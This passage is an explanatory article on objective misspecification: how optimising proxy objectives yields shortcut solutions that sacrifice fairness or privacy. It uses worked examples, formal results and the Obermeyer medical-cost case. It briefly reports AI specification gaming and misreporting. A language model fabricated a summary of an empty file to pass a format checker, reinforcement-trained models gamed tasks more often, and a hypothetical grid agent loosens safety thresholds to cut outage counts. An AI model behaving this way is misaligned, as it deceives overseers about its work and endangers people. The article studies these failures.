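# Objective misspecification and shortcut solutions: how optimising a proxy goal can violate fairness or privacy

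## Proxy objectives, shortcuts and the values they leave out

Objective misspecification is a difference between the objective that designers write down for a machine learning system and what they want the system to do. The objective is a number, such as a count of mistakes, a profit or a rating, and training makes it as large or as small as possible. A single number seldom captures everything people want, which usually includes values nobody wrote down, such as treating different groups fairly and not exposing personal information. Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals now use these systems to make or inform decisions about people, so an omission in the objective can lead to someone being denied a loan or a job, or having private information exposed.

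### Training a model

A model is a mathematical rule that turns inputs into outputs. Suppose a bank wants a model that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. It starts with records of past borrowers, each containing the facts known at the time (income, debts, payment history) and whether the borrower repaid. That outcome is the target variable, also called the label, which the model learns to predict. The objective compares the model's predictions with the recorded outcomes and returns one figure, such as the share of borrowers the model got wrong. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes training as a process of optimisation that gradually changes the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, to bring that figure down. The programmer writes the search that finds the rule for who gets a loan, not the rule itself, as the computer scientist Michael Kearns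 pointed out at a public discussion in Washington, Brookings' *The Ethical Algorithm* (2020).

For n past cases the usual objective is the average error:

R(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here xᵢ is what the bank knew about borrower i, yᵢ is what happened, f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong one. Every borrower has the same weight, 1/n, and nothing outside the sum affects the result. Developers then compute the same average on a test set of cases they held back at random. A good test score is evidence of little beyond similar average accuracy on further cases of the same kind.

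Chatbots and agents (AI systems that pursue a task through a series of actions) learn partly through reinforcement learning. A program or a person scores what the system did, and training adjusts the system to raise that score, called the reward. The same logic applies whether training raises a score or lowers one.

### Proxies, shortcuts and Goodhart's law

Nearly every objective is a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of the one they care about. Rudner and Toner point out that minimising errors on a given set of images has served well as a proxy for recognising any image, and that predicting the next word of a text has turned out to be a powerful proxy for answering sensibly. They distinguish the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (the proxy they write down) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). Misspecification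 in the strict sense is a mismatch between the ideal and design specifications, but a system can also depart from the ideal while scoring well on the design.

A shortcut is a way of scoring well on the objective that the designers did not intend and would not accept. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes an example. A language model is given small office tasks in separate text files and must save an answer to each, but the file that should contain an article to summarise is empty. According to the prompt, a program will check only whether each task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Anthropic model, found the empty file, read the scoring program, and scored well with a summary of an article that did not exist.

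How often models take shortcuts depends on the model and its training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each pair before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, with increases of 32% to 170%. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates of gaming ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) compared eight coding models on twenty tasks and found signs of gaming on all but two of the tasks, though it treats some of those signs as ordinary engineering.

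Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Rudner and Toner give an example from outside computing, a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing litter to its handler. The dolphin stored litter in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces, exchanging each one for a fish. Once litter deliveries earned fish, they were no longer a fair sign that the pool was getting cleaner.

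### Three different faults

When a system scores well but does harm, the cause may be a poorly chosen target, a shortcut the model uses to reach it, or something the objective leaves out. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to identify the cause.

A target is wrong when the recorded outcome is not what people care about, as when arrests stand in for crime or medical cost for medical need. Amazon once developed a tool that rated résumés from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired. According to Rudner and Toner, the tool learned to give lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Its target was resemblance to past hires, so predicting that target more accurately would not have made the tool fairer.

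A model takes a wrong route when its target is sound but it reaches that target using a cue that only happens to correlate with the answer. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels or position to tell them apart, and it learned position. It did well on new pictures made in the same way but did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere. The same paper describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token visible on the scan. It could then do reasonably well by using each hospital's pneumonia rate,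 without learning much about pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" only for rules like these, which work on test data similar to the training data but fail on different data; the wider sense given above also covers the invented summary.

A value missing from the objective is harder to see, because the model can predict the right target by acceptable means and still violate that value. The bank's model predicts repayment from relevant facts, yet most of its mistakes harm one group. Average error does not penalise this because it does not depend on which group the mistakes harm.

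Correcting a wrong target can improve both accuracy and fairness, as Aaron Roth, Kearns's co-author, argued at Brookings. He thought researchers talk somewhat too much about trade-offs, since real systems are so far from having the right data. Kearns added that better data still costs money to collect, which is often why a company settled for the proxy. A model that relies on a shortcut calls for tests in which the convenient cue no longer goes with the answer. When the objective leaves out a value such as fairness or privacy, that value has to be added explicitly, which may reduce accuracy. One system can have all three faults.

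### Corner solutions

Kearns and Roth's *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019) is largely about the values that proxy objectives leave out. In *Ethical Algorithm Design* (2020), a letter summarising the book's argument, they write that optimising a model with very many parameters often ends in "corner solutions", which "cannot be expected to satisfy any property that you didn't explicitly ask for". The term comes from the mathematics of optimisation, where the best solution often puts some quantities at the limits of their permitted range. They argue that one can be confident of little about a trained model except that it does well on its objective.

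Optimising a proxy objective does not guarantee that the values it omits will be respected. Some are, by luck or because they happen to coincide with accuracy, but a developer who has only the score has no grounds for assuming that any particular value is.

They also hold that the vast majority of documented cases of algorithmic bias do not seem to come from ill intent. In Brookings' *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, they cite a medical algorithm that led to worse outcomes for Black patients, the résumé tool, and a set of supposedly anonymous MRI scans that could be matched to patients' faces and names. They find no malice or obvious negligence in these cases, only standard methods. This is their reading of the known cases rather than a count, and hidden intent would be hard to document. Still, the cases fit the mechanism well. Roth said at Brookings that a malicious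 engineer would in some ways be easier to deal with, because regulators already have an idea of how to handle malfeasance.

The letter gives two examples of properties that standard training can fail to protect. Training often leads a model to memorise individual records in a way that lets outsiders recover them, an unintended breach of privacy. It also tends to produce higher error on minority groups, which simple arithmetic can explain.

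Take 1,000 people, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and two candidate rules for making some decision about them.

| | Errors in group A (900 people) | Errors in group B (100 people) | Total errors | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule X | 45 (5%) | 40 (40%) | 85 | 8.5% |
| Rule Y | 81 (9%) | 10 (10%) | 91 | 9.1% |

Minimising average error selects Rule X over Rule Y by six errors per thousand people, although X is wrong about two in every five members of group B. One percentage point of error is nine people in group A and one person in group B. Compared with X, Y makes 36 more errors in group A, an increase of four percentage points, and 30 fewer in group B. For Y to have the lower average error, its error rate in group B would have to be below 4%, which is lower than X's rate for the majority. Minimising average error would still select X if X were wrong about 45% of group B.

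The outcome also depends on group B's share of the population. If the same rules applied to a population in which group B made up 12% instead of 10%, Y would have the lower average, even though no one's view of fairness would have changed.

X makes fewer errors than Y, so anyone who thinks all wrong decisions are equally bad, whoever suffers them, has a reason to prefer it. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) contains a short proof that replacing a rule that minimises the average error, such as X, with one that has different group error rates must make at least one group worse off. If the new rule were worse for no group and better for some, its average error would be lower, and the original rule would not have been the minimum. Choosing between X and Y therefore means deciding who should bear the errors, and using only the average as the objective settles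 that question without any discussion.

Withholding group membership from the model does not solve this problem. Kearns and Roth note that it can make the problem worse, because the model must then apply one rule to two populations that need different ones.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, measured the effect in a model that marks short science answers by Californian eighth-graders. Pupils still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, and their top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of the total. On all five questions studied, training the model to minimise average error widened the gap in top marks between these pupils and the rest by 3.4% to 9.0% beyond the gap in the human marks. The researchers then added 20 artificial examples of the rare top-scoring answers. On one question, the model's excess gap in average marks fell from 0.028 to 0.008 of a mark, on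 a scale of zero to two. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 90.17% to 90.22%, so that figure alone would hardly have shown the improvement. These effects are small, and the researchers had deliberately cut the training data to 1% to imitate a scarce dataset, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for its usual size.

### Why accuracy is easier to specify

The bank's records show whether each loan was repaid, but not whether the bank treated the borrower fairly or kept their information confidential. Somebody has to define these values before they can be included in an objective, and people disagree about the definitions. For example, Rule X could be considered fairer because it wrongs fewer people, or Rule Y because it wrongs the two groups at nearly the same rate. Several reasonable measures of fairness contradict one another mathematically, as Kearns and Roth acknowledge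 in their Brookings article. A law can use vague words because judges decide the hard cases, but an objective has to be written as a formula before optimisation starts.

A fairness requirement that fits one setting may guard against the wrong error in another. In Kearns's lending example, the harmful mistake was refusing someone who would have repaid. For a prisoner whose release depends on a risk score, it is overestimating the risk. Privacy also depends on facts outside the dataset. Someone with face-recognition software and a photograph to compare could identify a person from a brain scan with the name removed.

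Violating fairness or privacy often leaves a model's score unchanged. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records several times over, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that sets the starting point of training. The resulting models had equivalent test scores but differed on stress tests, which probe one particular behaviour at a time. In some cases they differed on measures of fairness. If training responds only to the score, chance determines which of these models a developer gets. The results also suggest that developers can sometimes impose the behaviour they need without losing accuracy.

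The usual measurements can miss a side effect of optimising a proxy. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless habit in the company's models, using goblins and gremlins in metaphors, to a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. The reward happened to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. No evaluation score had dropped, and the company found the habit because users complained about the model's manner and a researcher had noticed the creatures. Anyone reading an affected answer could see them, but an applicant whom a lender wrongly refuses cannot tell from one refusal how often the same thing happens to people in the same group.

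## What optimisation does to a value the objective omits

Optimisation harms a value the objective omits when giving up some of that value makes a higher score possible. For example, a bank may train a model only to predict repayment. If more detailed information about applicants improves the predictions, the bank can raise the model's score by collecting more of it, and applicants lose some privacy with each improvement. The objective also omits convenient branch opening hours, but customers don't lose these because shortening them would not improve the predictions.

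### A model of an incomplete objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out how far optimisation can sacrifice a value the objective omits. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the state of the world is a list of numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute. The true utility U(s) measures how good the state is overall, and it rises whenever any attribute rises.

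Resources are scarce, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. The constraint function C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

The person gives a machine an objective that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). The machine gradually changes the world, within the limits, until the objective is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the route it takes.

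They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Suppose one were still above it. Lowering that attribute slightly would leave the objective unchanged and free some resources, which the machine could use to raise an attribute that the objective includes. The objective would then rise, so the state could not have been final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers optimise only those two. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, a total of 20. Maximising revenue plus engagement gives about 7.07 of each and nothing of the other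 two, a total of 14.1. In the paper's own simulation, true utility rises at first, then drops and ends below its starting level, whichever pair the designers choose.

Reducing an omitted attribute to its minimum may not be disastrous, because that minimum may still be acceptable. For the loss to be arbitrarily large, the model must also satisfy a condition called compactness. For any level of utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. This means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. Under this condition, optimisation is certain to end below any given level of utility if some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for the condition to hold, since each further gain in an included attribute adds less utility or takes more resources,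 while optimisation keeps reducing the omitted attributes to achieve it.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between accuracy, a, and privacy protection, p. The true value of the result is ln a + ln p, but the objective is only ln a. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as its input grows, and falls without limit as its input approaches zero.

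| Accuracy a | Privacy p | Objective, ln a | True value, ln a + ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

The objective and the true value rise together up to the even split, so a developer who checked at that stage would conclude that the objective was good. After that, the objective keeps rising while the true value falls. The last step in the table raises the objective by 0.009 and lowers the true value by 2.29.

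The loss of privacy in this example depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that accuracy and privacy share a limited budget. If a separate team had its own 5 units for privacy, maximising accuracy would not reduce them. The second is that nothing limits how much privacy can be lost. If a law required at least 2 units of privacy protection, the developer would stop at 8 units for accuracy and 2 for privacy, where the true value is 2.77. That is below the best possible value but far from ruinous.

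### When the loss has a limit

Real harms usually have a limit, even if a distant one. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical reply to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Neth argues that this makes compactness the wrong condition, too strong in one way and too weak in another.

The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every measure of utility that has a worst possible value. If the true values in the table were mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing their order, compactness would fail, but 9.99/0.01 would still be the worst row and maximising the objective would still lead there. The condition is also too weak because it does not show that anyone ends up worse off. With the legal minimum of 2 units, a developer who starts at 1/9 and maximises accuracy ends at 8/2, which raises the true value from 2.20 to 2.77 even though the objective is incomplete.

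Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in the best possible states, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Maximising the objective then never reaches the best state, though it may still improve on the present one. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today, so maximising the objective eventually does harm. With the floor at 2, a developer who starts at 5/5 satisfies Actual Balance and ends up worse off by optimising. One who starts at 1/9 satisfies only Minimal Balance. If the floor is raised to 5, even Minimal Balance fails, because maximising accuracy now leads to 5/5, the best possible split.

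Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the earlier theorem already shows that the omitted attributes end at their minimum values. It is still the more useful condition, because it replaces a technical property of utility functions with a question a designer can try to answer, namely whether things would be worse than they are now with as little of this value as possible. Neth acknowledges that these results, like the original ones, concern only where optimisation ends, so neither condition establishes how soon the harm arrives.

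Experiments can help to show whether a value competes with a particular objective. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. The training signal did not include truthfulness. After one form of this training, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The kinds of harmful content El and Zou measured increased in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% although the posts became slightly more popular. An omitted value can therefore sometimes gain from optimisation. Language models simulated the audience and counted the harmful messages, so the exact rates may not carry over to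 people.

### Freezing the other attributes, or revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies. One lets the objective refer to the full state of the world, so that the machine can improve the J chosen attributes while leaving all the others unchanged. Any gain in the objective is then a gain in true utility. If the developer starts with accuracy at 2, privacy at 5 and 3 units idle, keeping privacy at 5 lets accuracy rise to 5, and true utility rises from 2.30 to 3.22.

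Freezing the omitted attributes requires someone to tell the machine which ones to leave alone. These are often attributes that nobody listed or could measure, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the remedy to be hard to carry out reliably. Freezing also rules out good trade-offs. A developer who starts at 2/8 with no unused resources cannot make any change, although giving up some privacy protection would help.

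The other remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals, each time including the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the gain in true utility per unit of cost. In the example, the sensitivities are 1/a for accuracy and 1/p for privacy. At 2/8, accuracy has a sensitivity of 0.5 and privacy 0.125, so accuracy is the right objective for now. At 5/5, the two are equal and the developer should stop.

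Revising the objective works only if the machine sacrifices no more of an omitted value than its gains require. A machine that destroyed a great deal of privacy for a trivial gain in accuracy could do serious damage before the first revision, and the safest policy would be to switch it off at once. The world must also change little between revisions, and the machine must not interfere with them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining revision with freezing the omitted attributes leads to the best possible state, under further assumptions about the shape of the utility and cost functions. Neth objects that the combination requires measuring every attribute and its sensitivity, and that anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

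An objective that includes every value can still produce a bad result if the weights are wrong, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They imagine a restaurant whose AI manager has an objective that rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some such objectives are highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and satisfies nobody. The same thing happens with the 10 units of effort. If the objective is ln a + 0.01 ln p, the split that maximises it is about 9.90/0.10, and the true value is −0.02, barely different from the fourth row of the table. Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist but leave open how likely a designer is to choose one.

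Rewarding a step towards a value instead of the value itself carries a different risk. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, players climb a ladder on the way to a key. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) discusses agents that had learned from human choices to treat the top of the ladder as rewarding, and stayed there. The paper also proves, in a simple three-state example, that even slightly confusing the step with the value can lead to the worst possible average result.

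### How far to optimise

All these results assume that the machine really does maximise its objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that trained models almost never do, even when the objective is perfect. They divide the shortfall into three parts, none of which can be negative:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the ideal rule. Estimation error arises because training uses a limited sample instead of all the cases the model will meet. Optimisation error arises because the search ends before it finds the best setting. A model satisfies its objective exactly only if all three are zero, so an objective that included every value with the right weight would still not guarantee a model that respects them. Maier and colleagues consider estimation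 error the most consequential, because the sample in effect changes the objective. For example, the network that learned the position of stars and moons instead of their shape did so because its sample rewarded position.

Optimisation error, by contrast, can protect an omitted value. The highest possible value of ln a in the example is 2.30. Training that ends 0.1 short of this stops at about 9/1, with a true value of 2.20, while training that gets within 0.001 ends with a true value below −2. Developers often accept some optimisation error by stopping training early. Maier and colleagues recommend a limit of this kind for general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require a formula for the true goal.

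The urgency of such a limit depends on how the objective goes wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, or how often this gap takes extreme values. With some tails, pushing the measure to its extreme becomes useless, and with heavier ones it becomes harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) extend the analysis to cases where the gap depends on the goal, and find that the form of this dependence also affects the result.

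Some imperfect measures do no damage, although the everyday form of *Goodhart's law* suggests otherwise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a measure that overstates the truth by the same amount everywhere still ranks every option correctly. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, gives another case from the researcher Scott Garrabrant. If a measure and a goal are positively correlated and follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), choosing the option with the highest measure is still the best strategy.

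Maier and colleagues regard the harmful outcome as a plausible default for general-purpose systems, since the gap can grow along any dimension that the objective omits. This is a judgement, as their proofs cover only particular families of distributions, and they acknowledge that nobody can observe the tail that would determine whether the harmful outcome occurs.

For chatbots there is at least a measured guide. Developers commonly collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a reward model to those choices, and train the chatbot to score well on it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

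√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far training may move the chatbot from its starting behaviour. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings little benefit and risks making the answers worse. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons and a large reward model standing in for human judges. More data helps surprisingly little. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%.

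### Using this when designing a system

A designer can begin by listing the values that the objective omits and asking whether having less of each would allow a higher score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that runs the software of an electricity grid and is scored partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent can reduce the count by loosening the thresholds, at the risk of a far larger blackout. The grid designer's list would therefore include safety margins. For the bank, the list would include applicants' privacy, if more personal detail improves the predictions, and accuracy for a minority group, if one rule has to serve everybody.

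The next step for each value on the list is to establish how low it could fall and whether that would be worse than its present level. A legal minimum or a constraint built into training can raise this lowest level. Adding a measure of the value to the objective may also help, although optimising a fairness measure can make it a less reliable measure of fairness (Goodhart's law).

The designer then needs a rule for stopping. Neth suggests optimising the best available proxy until true utility starts to fall, then stopping and looking for a better one. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell. Harm may appear late, as when a leak is discovered years after the data were collected, or it may have an unrelated cause. Waiting for visible damage is therefore especially risky for privacy, and stopping early often sacrifices little of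 the objective. In the ten-unit example, a developer who stops at 8/2 instead of continuing to 9.9/0.1 gives up 0.21 of the objective and saves 2.78 of true value.

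## Choosing the quantity a model is trained to predict

The bank in the earlier examples has a record of the outcome it wants to predict, which is whether a borrower repays. Many organisations have no such record. An employer wants good employees and a hospital wants to find the patients who most need help, but neither is recorded directly, so someone has to choose a recorded quantity to predict instead. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, call this work problem formulation. They spent six months with a corporate data science team and found that people decided what to predict by negotiation, partly to suit the data and methods they had, and rarely considered values explicitly.

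The choice of target can make a system unfair before training begins. Some American universities predict how large a discount each applicant would need to enrol. A university can then split one needy student's $20,000 scholarship into four smaller ones for wealthier applicants. Because those students pay the rest of their fees, the university takes in an extra $240,000 over four years. A more accurate model would only move aid towards wealthy families more efficiently. Passi and Barocas cite the suggestion that another target, such as the most diverse intake that reaches a given graduation rate, would have led to different results.

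A target that looks reasonable can also disadvantage a group. The quality it measures may be less common in that group, or the available data may predict it less accurately for that group. The recorded values may also be wrong more often, or in a more harmful direction, for that group, which researchers call label bias. Arrests are the standard example, because they depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

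### A procedure

The following steps combine the questions Passi and Barocas raise with the method of a study of hospital patients described below.

1. Name the outcome that matters, in ordinary words, before looking at what the database contains.
2. List the recorded quantities that could stand in for it.
3. For each one, work out how the record comes about and whether the gap between record and outcome differs by group.
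4. Train a model on each candidate. Compare the models on outcomes they were not trained to predict, and compare the people they select.
5. Choose a target and write down the reasons.

The third step takes the most knowledge of the setting. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the outcome people care about, which nobody observes, and Y for the recorded proxy. Y can differ from Y* because of simple mismeasurement, but also because past decisions distorted the record. For example, a bank sees repayment only for the applicants it approved, and a hospital programme can raise a patient's recorded costs while improving the patient's health. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) adds that a bank sets the interest rate, which affects whether a borrower can repay. If the bank has charged one group more, that group's repayment record will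 make its members look riskier than they would have been at the same rate.

### Medical cost in place of medical need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, similar tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Researchers seldom see inside a commercial system, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, as well as data on the patients' later health.

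The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, with each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their doctor received a prompt to consider enrolling them.

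Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients who had the same scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Test results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The difference in blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality, according to estimates from earlier medical studies.

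The algorithm still predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The bias came from the relation between cost and illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so an accurate prediction of cost had to understate their needs. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to patients' distrust of doctors and doctors' bias.

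To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a score without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses from the year the algorithm was predicting, which no model has in advance. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the gap, and a real model with a better target might not reach it.

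Doctors made the final decisions on most referrals, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. That difference could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### Retraining on other targets

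Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on two thirds of the data. The models differed only in their target: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table shows what share of each outcome in the remaining data came from the patients each model scored in its top 3%.

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
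|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target, but all three do reasonably well on the others. The models trained on total cost and on chronic conditions predict avoidable costs almost equally well. The share of Black patients in the top group varies much more, nearly doubling from the first row to the last. A developer who looked only at predictive accuracy could defend any of the three models and might not notice how much the choice affects the group's racial make-up.

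The right quantity to predict depends on the programme's purpose. Total cost would be right for a programme meant to find expensive patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration and that they increase some routine costs, which favours predicting avoidable cost or chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost captures 4.3 percentage points more of the illness but 4.4 points less of the total costs.

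A developer may be able to make this comparison before collecting a full dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a measure called AEquity to the same three targets, using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available records. It finds that samples this small are enough to identify the target with the least bias.

### The algorithm and the rules since 2019

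The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the system. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that they and the company hoped to include such improvements in a future version. The 84% reduction comes from a trial on the company's data and does not show what hospitals later used.

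American rules on decision support tools in health care concentrate on inputs. The federal regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids health providers to discriminate through these tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify any tool with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to mitigate the risk of discrimination. The cost algorithm used age and sex, so a hospital would have to identify it. But it did not use race, and the duty to identify tools does not require anyone to examine the target, where the racial bias arose. After a court struck out the gender identity provisions of the 2024 rule behind this regulation, HHS, the US health department, confirmed in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rule on race, age and disability.

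A month later, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Disparate impact means a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone intended it. HHS argued that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged providers to make decisions by race to avoid trouble. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit care providers, notes that the change affects only Title VI, and that a 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped private individuals from suing over disparate impact under that law. HHS can no longer use Title VI to pursue cases where an algorithm harms a group through a badly chosen target and there is no sign of intent. It did not say in its announcement how it will treat such cases under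 the separate rule on decision tools.

### Why a fairness test can pass

The cost algorithm would have passed a test that compared its predictions with actual costs in each group. Fawkes and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring. A company trains a model to find good employees by predicting appraisal scores from résumés, then checks the model for fairness on appraisals it held back. Research has found that appraisals are often biased against some groups, so a model could pass this check and still be unfair to them.

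Suppose the company has 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are good at the job. Managers give good appraisals to all 50 of those men, only 30 of those women, and nobody else. The model learns to predict appraisals perfectly.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Good employees | 50 | 50 |
| Good appraisals | 50 | 30 |
| People the model selects | 50 | 30 |
| Share of well-appraised people selected | 100% | 100% |
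| Share of good employees selected | 100% | 60% |

A common fairness test compares the share of deserving people the model selects in each group. The model passes with no gap and no errors when measured against appraisals, but it misses two in every five women who have the quality the company cares about. Passi and Barocas point out that when the training and test data contain the same errors, no one can tell from the data when the model is making a mistake. A larger test set drawn from the same appraisals would not reveal these mistakes.

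Comparing the percentages of men and women the model selects would reveal the gap, 50% against 30%, because that calculation does not use the appraisals. Fawkes and colleagues found that this measure, demographic parity, was the most robust to errors in the data, and that measures which depend on the recorded outcome in more complicated ways were more fragile. But the company cannot tell from selection rates alone whether the appraisals are biased or fewer of the women are good at the job. To find out, it needs another measure of performance whose errors have a different source, such as work samples marked anonymously.

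### How much harm biased labels do

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, deliberately damaged training data to measure the effect on fairness. Their seven datasets covered income, employment, reoffending, violent crime, credit, chest X-rays and skin conditions. In one set of experiments they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's training records. In another they kept the records but changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. They did not alter the test data.

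Ceccon and colleagues also measured how well the other inputs predict a person's group, using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They call such inputs proxies, which is a different use of the word from the one here. The table gives some of their results. The last four columns show the gap between the groups in true positive rate, the share of people with a favourable recorded outcome whom the model identifies.

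| Dataset and attribute | How well inputs reveal the group | Original data | Group removed | 20% of outcomes changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Violent crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
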